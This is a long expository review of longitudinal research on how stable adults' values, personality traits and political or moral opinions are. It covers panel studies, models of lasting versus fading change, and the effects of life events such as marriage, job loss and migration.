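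Within individuals, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations (SD) a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. At those rates, over 12 years universalism would rise by about a quarter of an SD and stimulation would fall by slightly less than a fifth. Benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, which contradicts the common belief that people become steadily more conformist with age.

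In both analyses, young adults change most, but the results differ for self-direction, hedonism, and universalism after young adulthood. Some of these differences may come from scoring. Leijen and colleagues count "freedom" towards self-direction, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu count it towards universalism. One team measures power by "social recognition" alone, while the other makes it a third of its achievement scale. The larger sample is also limited because its members answered only about three times on average, and nobody was followed for more than 11 of the 45 years the age curves cover.

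Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that roughly half of all variation in value scores is within individuals. They interpret this half as change, but it includes measurement error and temporary swings. Steady individual trends explained only about 1% to 2% of the total variation, though some people changed twice as fast as the average and others did not change at all.

The argument over generations concerns only averages. Average conformity stayed flat in every Dutch generation, yet people's rank order on conformity correlated at .43 over 12 years, no higher than for values whose averages changed. Inglehart could be right that a society's average values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, even though many people change their own priorities in directions that cancel out.

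### Evidence from other countries

Two German samples cover longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. They compared this group with 7,833 people of similar birth years from the German Socio-Economic Panel, whose value questions span 26 years, from an average age of about 21 to 45. Only 22% of the larger group answered across the whole period. Both samples have scores for the four broad poles of Schwartz's circle instead of the ten values.

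In the general population, openness to change fell by about 0.7 standard deviations (SD) of the 1990 scores, and self-enhancement fell by 0.5 to 0.7 SD, depending on education. Conservation rose by about 0.6 SD and self-transcendence by 0.3 SD. Most of this change happened between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Among the activists, conservation rose by about 0.4 SD and the other changes were smaller. Their openness to change dipped during their thirties and then returned to its starting level.

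The people in each sample were born within about a dozen years of one another, so generational replacement cannot explain these shifts. Values apparently keep changing after 21, and even after 28. But the general-population figures may overstate how much people's deeper priorities changed. The survey measured conservation with questions about the importance of having children and a happy partnership, and openness partly with questions about travel. Many people who want neither a partner nor a child at 21 have both at 45, and their answers would change even if their general attitude to tradition and order did not.

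*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealand adults aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities highly stable. Among women, the stability of conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined. Later accounts of the study's average changes conflict. Leijen and colleagues cite it as evidence that conservation and self-transcendence rise within individuals, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that people's ratings of all four broad values, including these two, fell. A fall in all four does not by itself show that priorities changed order, since respondents may just have become less willing to give high ratings.

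*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) measured the values of 270 people, aged 20 to 28 at the start, three times at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged .69 over the first interval and .77 over the second. Individual value profiles also became more stable, with three-quarters of participants having profile correlations above .45 over the first interval and above .61 over the second. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level.

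The correlations from these studies look contradictory when set side by side.

| Sample | Age at the start | Years between tests | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel | 16–84 | 1–3 | .53 on average |
| Dutch panel | 16–84 | 12 | .44 on average |
| German general population | about 21 | 2–9 | .32 to .72 |
| German peace activists | about 28 | 3–4 | .48 to .69 |
| Young adults tested by Vecchione and colleagues | 20–28 | 4 | .69, then .77 on average |
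| Australian adults tested by Bardi and colleagues | 18–67 | 2 | .26 to .58 |

Adults of all ages in Australia look less stable over two years than people in their twenties do over four, and differences in measurement explain more of this than age or the length of the interval. Vecchione and colleagues' averages of .69 and .77 for people in their twenties are probably corrected for measurement error, because short value scales are seldom reliable enough to give .77 from raw scores. When Bardi and colleagues gave schoolchildren a version of the same questionnaire, the reliability of its scales ranged from .47 to .79. The Dutch panel's corrected figures of .65 to .82 over 12 years are close to Vecchione and colleagues' averages. The Australian adults had to pick the most and least important values from a series of short lists, which is quite different from rating each value.

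Age and the time between measurements do matter within a single study. The lowest correlation in the German panel, .32 for self-transcendence, was between ages 26 and 35. This nine-year gap was the longest in the panel and included the period when most people move into family life. Self-transcendence correlated .56 over the four years from 42 to 46.

Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability. Average changes were small and rarely matched theoretical predictions or the differences between age groups in one-off surveys. Those surveys are therefore a poor guide to how a given person's values will develop.

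### Whether change follows the circle

Bardi and colleagues tested whether neighbouring values rise and fall together and opposite values move in opposite directions. They subtracted each person's earlier score on every value from the later one and checked which changes went together.

| Participants | Time between tests | Misfit, free map | Misfit, map forced to fit the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
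| 811 pupils in and near Germany | 9 months | .07 | .07 |
| 129 British students | about 1 year | .17 | .19 |
| 119 British students | 3 months | .15 | .23 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | .09 | .12 |

The misfit columns show how well two maps represent the changes in values, with 0 a perfect fit and .20 a fair one. For both maps, a computer placed values that tended to change together close to one another and values that changed in opposite directions far apart. It placed the values freely on the first map but kept each one within its theoretical quarter of the circle on the second. This restriction made the fit only slightly worse in three of the studies. It worsened the fit more in the three-month study, where stimulation and hedonism changed in opposite directions even though the theory places them next to each other.

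In three of the four studies, universalism and benevolence swapped the positions the theory gives them. As people came to care more about equality or the environment, they tended to care less about their own independence, although the theory places universalism and self-direction close together. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people see the personal sacrifices universalism requires at once, but that its link with independent judgement takes longer to influence them.

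The circle describes the direction of change better than its amount. Its two axes explained only 33% to 36% of the variation in change scores, so most of the movement in any one value was either error or specific to that value. Relative scoring may also have made the results fit the theory better, since one value can rise only if others fall. The Australian questionnaire did not use the usual adjustment, but respondents chose the most and least important value from a list, which also forces a trade-off.

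Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed plain ratings from the German panels, so all values could have risen together. Instead, in the general population, conservation rose while openness to change fell, and self-transcendence rose while self-enhancement fell. These are group averages, so they do not prove that the same individuals made both changes. Vecchione and colleagues examined individuals and found that their changes also followed the circle of values.

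### Changes that broad values hide

The ten basic values may be too broad to show some differences between age groups. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 20-item survey that 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 had filled in on *TIME* magazine's website. According to *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026), older people sometimes placed more weight than younger people on one item within a basic value and less on another. Within conformity, they placed more weight on respect but less on behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping.

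The four broad poles explained about 4% of the variation in age, and the 20 single items about 12%. A computer model using the items correctly identified the older of two people 80% of the time when they were at least 20 years apart in age. Most differences in values are thus unrelated to age, even at the level of single items.

The survey questioned each person once, and young Americans dominated the sample, so it cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. But it gives reason to doubt that a stable average means no change. The Dutch conformity scale, for example, combines "polite" and "obedient". If politeness gained as much importance over the 12 years as obedience lost, the scale would show no change.

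### Are values less stable than traits?

Raw correlations suggest that basic values are less stable than personality traits. In a Dutch sample, values correlated about .53 over one to three years, while broad personality traits in adults usually correlate between .6 and .75 over more than six years. But many value scales have only two or three items, compared with eight or more for a typical trait scale, and shorter scales contain more measurement error, which lowers correlations.

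Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, measured values and personality traits in the same people, which makes the comparison fairer. They questioned 864 American adults, with an average age of 36, up to four times at yearly intervals. Their eight value scales covered values such as materialism, self-interest and duty to the group, rather than Schwartz's ten values. Scores three years apart correlated between .54 and .75 for the value scales and between .68 and .84 for the six traits.

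Much of that difference was already present after one year, when correlations ranged from .69 to .82 for values and from .76 to .88 for traits. The correlation for materialism, the most stable value scale, fell from .82 after one year to .75 after three, keeping 91% of its one-year level. Extraversion, the most stable trait, kept 95%, and honesty, the least stable, kept 89%. Materialism, at least, therefore lost about as much stability after the first year as the traits did. Average levels also changed slowly. At the observed rate, a person's belief in putting self-interest first would take about 52 years to fall by one SD.

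Ratings by other people also suggest that values are stable. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) asked acquaintances to describe the participants' values and traits twice, three years apart. The acquaintances' ratings of values were as stable as their ratings of traits. This could partly be because people rarely revise their view of a friend, but that would apply to traits as much as to values.

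Values are therefore measured less reliably than traits, and the evidence for a real difference in overall stability is weak. But values and traits may differ in how stability varies with a person's score. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, on 20 narrowly defined values, and 2,424 of them on 15 components of the Big Five. They estimated stability separately for people with low, middling and high scores.

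The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Someone who puts fairness above almost everything, for example, is more likely to hold to it than someone who ranks it in the middle. Personality traits were about equally stable at every level, and often slightly less stable at the extremes, so a very sociable person's sociability is no more fixed than anyone else's. People may hold on to their most important values because they defend and act on them. They may also answer less consistently about things they seldom think about, in which case some of the pattern is measurement error. Either way, an old questionnaire is a better guide to a person's most important values than to the order of the rest.

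## Whether measured change lasts or fades

A person's past questionnaire answers predict their present ones less well as the years pass, but the correlations described so far don't show where this decline ends. Suppose a woman scores 40 on conscientiousness at age 30 and 55 at age 32. These two scores can't show whether the change will last. She may have become more orderly, in which case 55 is the best guess for her score at 34. Or she may be having an unusual year under a strict new manager and will return to about 40 when she changes jobs.

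A third test can distinguish changes that last from changes that fade. If changes last, people's third scores should on average be closer to their second scores than to their first. If changes fade before the third test, the first and second scores should predict the third equally well. Researchers need scores from many people to tell which is happening, because each score contains measurement error.

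A correlation between two tests can't show whether differences between people last or eventually fade. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, illustrate this with adult Big Five correlations collected by Costa and McCrae, which average about .65. One curve through these data falls to zero as the interval between tests grows, while another levels off at about .55. Fraley and Roberts call for at least three tests and preferably many more. Schimmack, the psychologist who writes Replication Index, argues that it takes four to estimate how much of a trait is permanent. Three equally spaced tests provide only two different intervals, which is too few to estimate how much of a score is error, how much is permanent and how fast the rest fades.

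### Three models with the same one-year correlation

One formula covers the main possibilities, for scores already corrected for measurement error:

correlation after t years = s + (1 − s) × aᵗ

Here, s is the share of the differences between people that never changes, and a is the correlation of the rest from one year to the next.

In the first model, accumulating drift, no part of a person's score is permanent (s = 0). Chance events shift people's scores every year, and nothing draws them back to a level of their own. A one-year correlation of r becomes r to the power t after t years, which falls towards zero. In the second model, each person has a fixed set point, and fluctuations around it fade within a few years, so the correlation drops a little and then levels off at s. The third model is a mixture, in which part of each person's score is fixed and part drifts slowly. In the table,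 all three models have a one-year correlation of .95.

| Model | s | a | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating drift | 0 | .95 | .95 | .60 | .08 |
| Set point with fluctuations | .90 | .50 | .95 | .90 | .90 |
| Mixture | .50 | .90 | .95 | .67 | .50 |

Even ten years may not be enough to tell drift from the mixture, because a small mistake about the questionnaire's reliability could make one model look like the other. A raw correlation of .48 is corrected to .60 if the reliability is .80, and to .67 if it is .72. After 50 years, the correlations predicted by the two models are far apart.

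All three models concern rank order, so a set point here is a person's place in the group, and the group's average can still rise or fall.

### What the trait data favour

Fraley and Roberts took the correlations that Roberts and DelVecchio had gathered and sorted them by the exact ages at which each study tested its participants. They then built a model with three influences on personality. Chance events change people. People and their surroundings influence each other, as when a sociable woman chooses outgoing friends who keep her sociable. A constant factor, such as a person's genes, acts throughout life and gives each person a level to return to. Without the constant factor, the predicted correlations fall to zero.

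For neuroticism between ages 1 and 30, the full model predicted the corrected correlations with a root mean square error of about .19. The error rose to .21 without the two-way influence between people and their surroundings, .25 without the constant factor, and .48 without chance events. These results favour a permanent component, though even the full model fits loosely.

The evidence that correlations with measurements taken in infancy level off is also thinner than it appears. Fraley and Roberts describe a plateau at .20 to .30 for neuroticism first measured at age 1, but their table has only two correlations after age 6 with that first measurement, .12 at age 15 and .18 at age 20.

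For traits first measured in adolescence, the model predicts that stability levels off at about .20 before correction. This is close to the 50-year average in Project Talent, even though none of the studies behind the prediction lasted more than 30 years. The predictions for individual traits were less accurate. Damian and colleagues report that these predictions ranged from .18 for openness to .36 for conscientiousness, but the openness scale was the most stable of the ten (.34), and the three conscientiousness scales ranged from .09 to .30.

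A single 50-year correlation doesn't rule out drift either, because drift may slow as people age. Under pure drift, successive correlations multiply. Multiplying Roberts and DelVecchio's 6.7-year estimates from age 16 to 66, after correcting each for a reliability of .80, gives a correlation between .25 and .30, not far below the corrected .31 in Project Talent. Deciding between the models requires testing the same adults repeatedly.

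Anusic and Schimmack (2016) pooled longitudinal studies in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*. Their model divides scores into a stable part, a changing part and a momentary part, which includes passing moods and error. With the momentary part excluded, 83% of the variation in personality traits was stable and 17% was changing. The changing share was 42% to 56% for life satisfaction, self-esteem and everyday feelings, and changes in well-being also lasted longer than changes in traits. How content someone is now is therefore harder to predict from a 20-year-old measurement than how sociable they are.

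Schimmack's later account of the same meta-analysis reports less stability, with about 70% of reliable variation fixed and 30% changing. In that account, the changing part correlates only .3 from one year to the next, so a typical deviation would be almost gone after three years.

His 2019 reanalysis of the German Socio-Economic Panel used four rounds of personality questions asked between 2005 and 2017. Only three questions measured each trait, so he used a statistical model to correct for measurement error and for people's tendencies to agree with everything and to describe themselves favourably. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to his estimates.

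| Trait | Fixed share | Changing part, correlation over 1 year | Changing part, correlation over 4 years | Implied overall correlation after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .67 | .79 | .38 | .70 |
| Extraversion | .74 | .77 | .36 | .76 |
| Openness | .71 | .79 | .38 | .74 |
| Agreeableness | .69 | .65 | .18 | .69 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .70 | .24 | .65 |

About two-thirds of the differences between adults look permanent, and changes fade more slowly than in the meta-analysis. If a woman was more anxious than usual for her in 2009, on average 38% of that deviation would remain in 2013 and 14% in 2017. Schimmack concludes that Costa and McCrae's image of personality as set like plaster is too rigid but broadly right.

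However, twelve years is a short time from which to infer permanence. If the "fixed" part of neuroticism were 75% of the total and lost 1% of its stability a year, while the other quarter faded slightly faster than Schimmack estimates, the overall correlations after 4, 8 and 12 years would be .80, .71 and .67. His model gives .80, .72 and .69. Such small differences would be hard to detect in a panel with three questions per trait, but after 40 years the correlation would be .50 instead of .67.

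### Political and moral opinions

Sociologists have applied the same test to opinions. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how adults answer questions on topics such as working mothers. Under *active updating*, which corresponds to drift, people revise their last answer in light of new experience, so changes carry forward. Under *settled dispositions*, which corresponds to a set point, people have a baseline formed early in life, and current events move their answers only briefly.

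The data came from the General Social Survey, which questioned three panels of American adults three times each between 2006 and 2014, at two-year intervals. For each of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, Kiley and Vaisey estimated this equation:

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

β shows how predictable the third answer is, and φ shows how the prediction divides between the earlier two. If dispositions are settled, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is .5. If people update, the second answer is the better guide, and φ rises towards 1.

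One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of those changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, or 57%, so a changed answer predicted the next one only slightly better than chance.

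Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change, but this probably understates how many people changed. If everyone who had truly changed repeated the new answer and the others split evenly, a surplus of 18 would mean that about 37 people had truly changed, or 1.6% of the sample. By either count, most of the changed answers did not reflect a lasting change of mind.

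Of the 183 questions, 75 (about 40%) showed no sign of lasting change and 108 showed at least some. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that, on most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change over a two-year interval, and that no question exceeded 5%. Some of the highest percentages came from questions whose subject had changed. For example, confidence in the executive branch shifted most clearly in the panel that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama, but people who distrust one president and trust the next may not have changed their principles.

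Age made a consistent difference for only 22 of the 108 questions. On 14 of them, lasting change was more common among younger adults. When respondents were split at age 30, the older group showed no sign of lasting change on several questions, including whether most people can be trusted and how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. On the other eight, lasting change was more common among older adults. These included whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to consider until middle age. The remaining 86 questions showed some lasting change but no consistent age pattern.

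Public behavior also changed more durably than private opinions. Someone who starts going to church or a bar makes friends there, and those friends help keep the habit going. Changes of political party lasted more often than changes in political ideology. Opinions on gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions showed evidence of lasting change, at a time when prominent politicians were also changing their positions.

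Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, retested the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars. Splitting the data makes rare changes harder to detect, which may partly explain the drop from the 108 questions that showed some updating in the first analysis.

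Both analyses can miss real change. Measurement error pulls φ towards .5, so attitudes measured with noisy questions look settled. The constant in the first equation absorbs any shift that is the same for everyone. Neither method can estimate precisely how many people change, and rare changes, such as adopting extremist attitudes, would be hard to detect. Most importantly, each panel lasted four years, and changes too slow to detect in that time may matter over forty.

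In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) analyzed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar characteristics from six long-running panel studies in five countries. He found lasting change during adulthood, but it was small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers fluctuated a great deal from year to year, and people in younger generations differed more from one another in how they changed.

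Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these results conflict less than they seem to. In their view, earlier researchers held a "tournament of models" over whether people change and neglected how much they change. Using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, they measured what share of the lasting differences in people's answers comes from change within individuals. Such change was common but generally small, and in the United States it was less common among college graduates. In a revised version of the paper, they describe a consensus that most attitudes, values and practices show little persistent change in adulthood, although some people make large shifts.

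### Politics over half a lifetime

Two American studies followed political views for much longer. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from well-off, conservative families, and many grew more liberal while studying among liberal teachers and students. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb used further surveys from around 1960 and from 1984 in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), and found that most of the women had remained liberal into old age. Because researchers questioned the women on three occasions, the study can show that the change at college lasted. Many had also married men and made friends who shared their views, a kind of mutual influence that Fraley and Roberts include in their model. However, the women were an unusual group, and they changed at an age when opinions are still forming.

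*Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?* (Peterson, Smith and Hibbing, 2020) used a panel study that followed American high school seniors from 1965 to 1997, when they were about 50. Their political attitudes were very stable over those 32 years. Among those who switched sides, more liberals became conservative than conservatives became liberal, so the popular belief is right about the direction of change but exaggerates how often it happens.

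Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, found that changes in personality traits didn't predict changes in political attitudes. They surveyed Australian twins and their siblings twice, about ten years apart. Of the 7,610 adults in the first round, 5,904 took part in the second. Almost half had changed their marital status, had children, or changed their job or education in the meantime. Political attitudes were often more stable than the traits that supposedly shape them. With only two rounds, the study can't show whether the changes that did occur lasted.

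### Forty years under each model

The three models give very different forecasts for a person first tested at 30 and again at 70. The table uses the same values as before, with a one-year correlation of .95.

| Model | Correlation after 40 years | Chance that two people keep their order | Best guide to the person now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating drift | .13 | 54% | the latest record |
| Set point with fluctuations | .90 | 86% | the average of all records |
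| Mixture | .51 | 67% | an average that favours recent records |

For adult personality, a mixture of a fixed part and a changing part fits the evidence best. Schimmack's estimates imply a 40-year correlation between .64 and .74, depending on the trait, or about .50 for neuroticism if the fixed part slowly erodes. Across these estimates, two adults would keep their order on a trait 67% to 77% of the time over 40 years. Predictions are much less accurate for someone first tested at 16.

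Over a few years, opinions seem to return to a set point more than they change for good, but even low rates of lasting change add up. If 1% of people change their minds for good on a question every two years, and everyone is equally likely to do so, 18% will have changed at least once after 40 years. At 2%, the figure is 33%. Both figures are probably too high for a typical question if the same few people account for most of the changes, and some of those who change will later change back.

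If a trustee has a client's answers from age 30 onward and the client suddenly contradicts them at 60, the earlier answers are still good evidence of what she will say at 62. If she repeats the new answer at 62 and 64, the change is unlikely to be temporary, and the answers from her thirties should count for much less.

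## What changes people: events, deliberate effort and illness

Getting married, starting a job or losing a spouse shifts the average person's traits by a small fraction of a standard deviation (SD), and most of that shift disappears within a few years. Psychotherapy shifts traits by about a third of an SD, and Alzheimer's disease can lower conscientiousness by two SD or more. Fewer people experience the causes with the largest effects, and dementia mostly develops late in life.

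### Life events and personality traits

There is good reason to expect events such as starting a job, marriage, parenthood and bereavement to change people, because they bring new roles or end old ones. Someone who starts a job, for example, has to be punctual and organised every working day. This behaviour may become a habit and spread to the rest of life, so that the person eventually scores higher on conscientiousness.

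Two large analyses tested whether ten common events have such effects. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) combined 44 studies with 121,187 participants and compared scores from before and after an event, on average two and a half years apart. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven panel studies with 196,256 participants from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It adjusted for ordinary change with age and compared each person's scores only with their own scores at other times, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as childhood circumstances.

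The table lists the statistically significant changes in the Big Five, in SD.

| Event | Bühler and colleagues, before to after | Haehner and colleagues, within two years after |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship | conscientiousness +0.15 | none |
| Marriage | openness −0.18 | openness −0.05 |
| Birth of a child | extraversion −0.10 | openness −0.09 |
| Separation | none | agreeableness +0.08 |
| Divorce | conscientiousness +0.10 | agreeableness +0.08 |
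| Death of a spouse | none | extraversion −0.08 |
| Graduation | emotional stability +0.16 | none |
| First or new job | conscientiousness +0.28 | conscientiousness +0.05, emotional stability +0.03, agreeableness +0.03 |
| Unemployment | emotional stability +0.10, conscientiousness −0.06 | none |
| Retirement | none | none |

These changes are small. A rise of 0.28 SD moves an average person to a score higher than 61% of people, and a rise of 0.05 SD to a score higher than 52%.

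The two columns agree on only two effects, and both are much smaller in the panel studies. The larger estimate for work, 0.28, comes from 612 people starting their first job. The smaller one comes from 33,363 people starting a new job, including more than 2,000 Americans over 50, for whom it was almost certainly not their first. A first job may well change people more than a later one does, but the larger estimate is also much less precise.

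Haehner and colleagues used the earlier meta-analysis to predict which traits would rise and fall after each event, but overall the predictions did no better than chance. The significant effects on the Big Five averaged 0.05 SD, so the average across all effects, significant or not, must be smaller. The ten events explained about 0.04% of the variation in people's trait scores over time.

Other research is just as inconsistent. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compared four reviews, including these two, and found no effect that appeared in all four. Five effects appeared in three of the reviews. Two of these were that people became more conscientious when they entered working life and more agreeable after divorce. *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood* found that neither leaving home nor graduating from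 school affected how young people's Big Five traits changed.

Timing may explain some of the contradictions, because people often begin to change before the event. In the panel studies, conscientiousness was 0.09 SD lower than usual in the year before a divorce, and emotional stability was 0.06 SD lower in the year before someone lost a job. If researchers take their "before" measurement that year, a return to normal will look like growth. That could be why Bühler and colleagues found that divorce made people more conscientious and unemployment made them more emotionally stable.

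Most effects in the panel studies were negligible more than two years after the event. Life satisfaction reacts more strongly than traits do, but it also largely recovered, consistent with the set-point model. After the death of a spouse, it was 0.47 SD lower in the first year, the largest effect in the analysis, and 0.26 SD lower in the second, with no significant effect after that.

Both analyses relied on self-reports, and two-thirds of the studies that Bühler and colleagues collected had no comparison group of people who had not experienced the event. In the studies with such a group, accounting for it reduced the average effect size only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09 SD.

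Personality changes can also cause life events. Wright and Jackson (2023), in *Do Changes in Personality Predict Life Outcomes?*, used seven data sets with 81,980 people and found that changes in traits sometimes predicted later changes in people's lives, including marriage and divorce. If a man becomes more irritable at 45 and divorces at 48, his friends may later blame the divorce for his irritability, even though the irritability came first.

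### Why averages hide individual change

Small average effects can hide large changes in individuals, as the flat average for vigor did in Project Talent. Haehner and colleagues think this is likely for life events, because two people who lose their jobs may have very different experiences. One may lose the work that organised his life, while the other may escape a boss she hated.

A study of medical students in Geneva shows how much individuals can diverge from their group's average. Abbiati and Cerutti (2023), in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, tested 244 students at the start of their six-year course, when their average age was 21, and again at the end. Rank-order stability averaged .56 across the Big Five.

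| Trait | Average change, in SD | Reliably fell | Reliably rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.72 | 1.2% | 14.3% |
| Neuroticism | −0.29 | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| Extraversion | +0.04 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Openness | −0.03 | 3.3% | 1.2% |

Measurement error alone would put about 2.5% of students in each of the last two columns. Neuroticism fell on average, as the maturity principle predicts, but 7% of students became reliably more neurotic (13% of the men and 2% of the women). Conscientiousness also fell on average, contrary to the principle, but 7% of students became reliably more conscientious.

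The students' agreeableness rose more than any life event in the two large analyses could explain. Even so, if the changes followed a bell curve consistent with the published average change and rank-order stability (.50), about a quarter of the students scored lower at the end than at the start. Some of those declines were measurement error.

Only 14% of the students rose reliably, despite the large average rise, partly because the threshold was high. With a reliability of .65, a student's score had to rise by 1.64 SD to count. Under the same curve, 18% of students would rise by more than that and 1% would fall by more than that.

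The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that medical training caused any of these changes. Agreeableness tends to rise in early adulthood anyway, though rarely by so much in five or six years. The conscientiousness result may reflect how students were selected, since only those who had passed a competitive examination at the end of their first year stayed in the study. If some of them had scored unusually high at the start partly by chance, their later scores would tend to be lower.

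To confirm that a life event pushes people in opposite directions, researchers would have to show that changes vary more among people who experience it than among those who don't. They would also need to know who changes in which direction, which they don't yet. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes*, a review of 23 studies with 82,374 participants, found that people's traits developed differently after important events, but that no set of characteristics consistently predicted how a given person would react.

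Oeltjen and Kandler looked for such characteristics in 623 people. They tested them three times over four years and also had friends and relatives rate them. They found several effects of events, but these depended on the person's age and gender, how they viewed the event, how long ago it had happened, whether it had happened before, and who did the rating. With so many conditions and so few people, some of the effects may be due to chance. A trustee who learns that a client has been widowed therefore has little basis for predicting whether or how the client's personality will change.

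### Life events and values

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, a training programme or a period of time. The average effect was 0.33 SD, several times larger than the effects of events on traits in the panel studies. The table gives the results for the four poles of Schwartz's circle. A dash means Pop and David report no significant result.

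| Cause | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing time | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Regional economic change | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| War and terrorism | – | 0.94 | – | – |
| Deliberate intervention | 0.51 | – | 0.50 | – |

Every number in the table is positive, even for opposite poles, which should move in opposite directions. Pop and David did not predict a direction for any effect, and they appear to have averaged the size of changes regardless of whether values rose or fell. That way, a rise of 0.3 SD in one study and a fall of 0.3 SD in another would average 0.3 SD instead of zero. If so, the figures show how much values moved but not which values an event strengthens.

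An event's effects should be compared with change over time alone, because people's values would have changed somewhat without the event. Emigration had smaller effects than time alone on all three poles with a result, and education's effect was no more than 0.01 SD larger than that of time alone on any of them. The studies covered different lengths of time, so these comparisons don't prove that emigration and education have no effect, but the meta-analysis gives no evidence that they do.

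The studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain. Pop and David report that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, which they consider too high for a single overall effect to mean much. The studies range from 36 to 54,931 participants and include children, students and soldiers. The tables also omit non-significant results, which makes the remaining effects look larger and more consistent than they are.

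The effect for war and terrorism is the largest, but it comes from only three samples that mix children and adults. The published table wrongly gives its standard error as 5.847, which Pop and David attribute to small samples and mixed age groups. The published confidence interval, from 0.62 to 1.25, implies a standard error of about 0.16. The Z value, which is the effect divided by its standard error, is also listed as 5.847, so it was probably copied into the wrong column. The estimate is therefore more precise than the table suggests, but three samples are too few to say how war changes values in general.

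Individual studies provide more evidence about the direction of change. Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova report in *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (2006) that Finnish adolescents and students gave more importance to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than before. They were thousands of kilometres from the attacks, so news of a threat may be enough to raise concern for security, at least for a time.

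Migration is a good test of whether surroundings change values because it changes so much of a person's surroundings at once. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting soon after they entered it, which suggests that they had chosen it partly because of their values. Values then adapted further mainly among the migrants, whose lives had changed most.

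Such adaptation may not last. *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo, 2013) reports that the values of people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland shifted after the move, then returned towards their earlier levels. The migrants were still living in Finland, so the new surroundings alone had not sustained the change.

Smaller events seem to matter less. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, followed middle-aged adults for nine years and found that neither good nor bad life events were related to changes in their values. They conclude that values are stable in midlife, but the correlations between people's answers over time were only .13 to .23, far below those in the Dutch panel. Either these people's values changed a great deal or the questionnaire measured them poorly, in which case it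 could easily have missed the effect of an event.

### Two routes to a change in values

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that values change through an automatic route and an effortful one. In their account, a value works like a habit of interpretation. Someone who cares a lot about security, for example, tends to notice risks that others overlook.

Suppose a freelance designer takes a job in airport security. On the automatic route, the signs, the scanners and his colleagues' conversation remind him of security dozens of times a day, and each reminder makes the value a little easier to call to mind the next time. After months of this, he also begins to see risks at home and on holiday, and to act on them. Security has become more important to him, although he never decided that it should.

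A change in values through effort begins when something clashes with a person's present priorities. A man may see a colleague's carelessness almost cause a disaster and realise that he has always treated rules as a nuisance. He thinks about what matters to him and concludes that he has undervalued security. The new priority lasts if he keeps acting on it and the people around him support it. With practice, it needs less thought and can become automatic.

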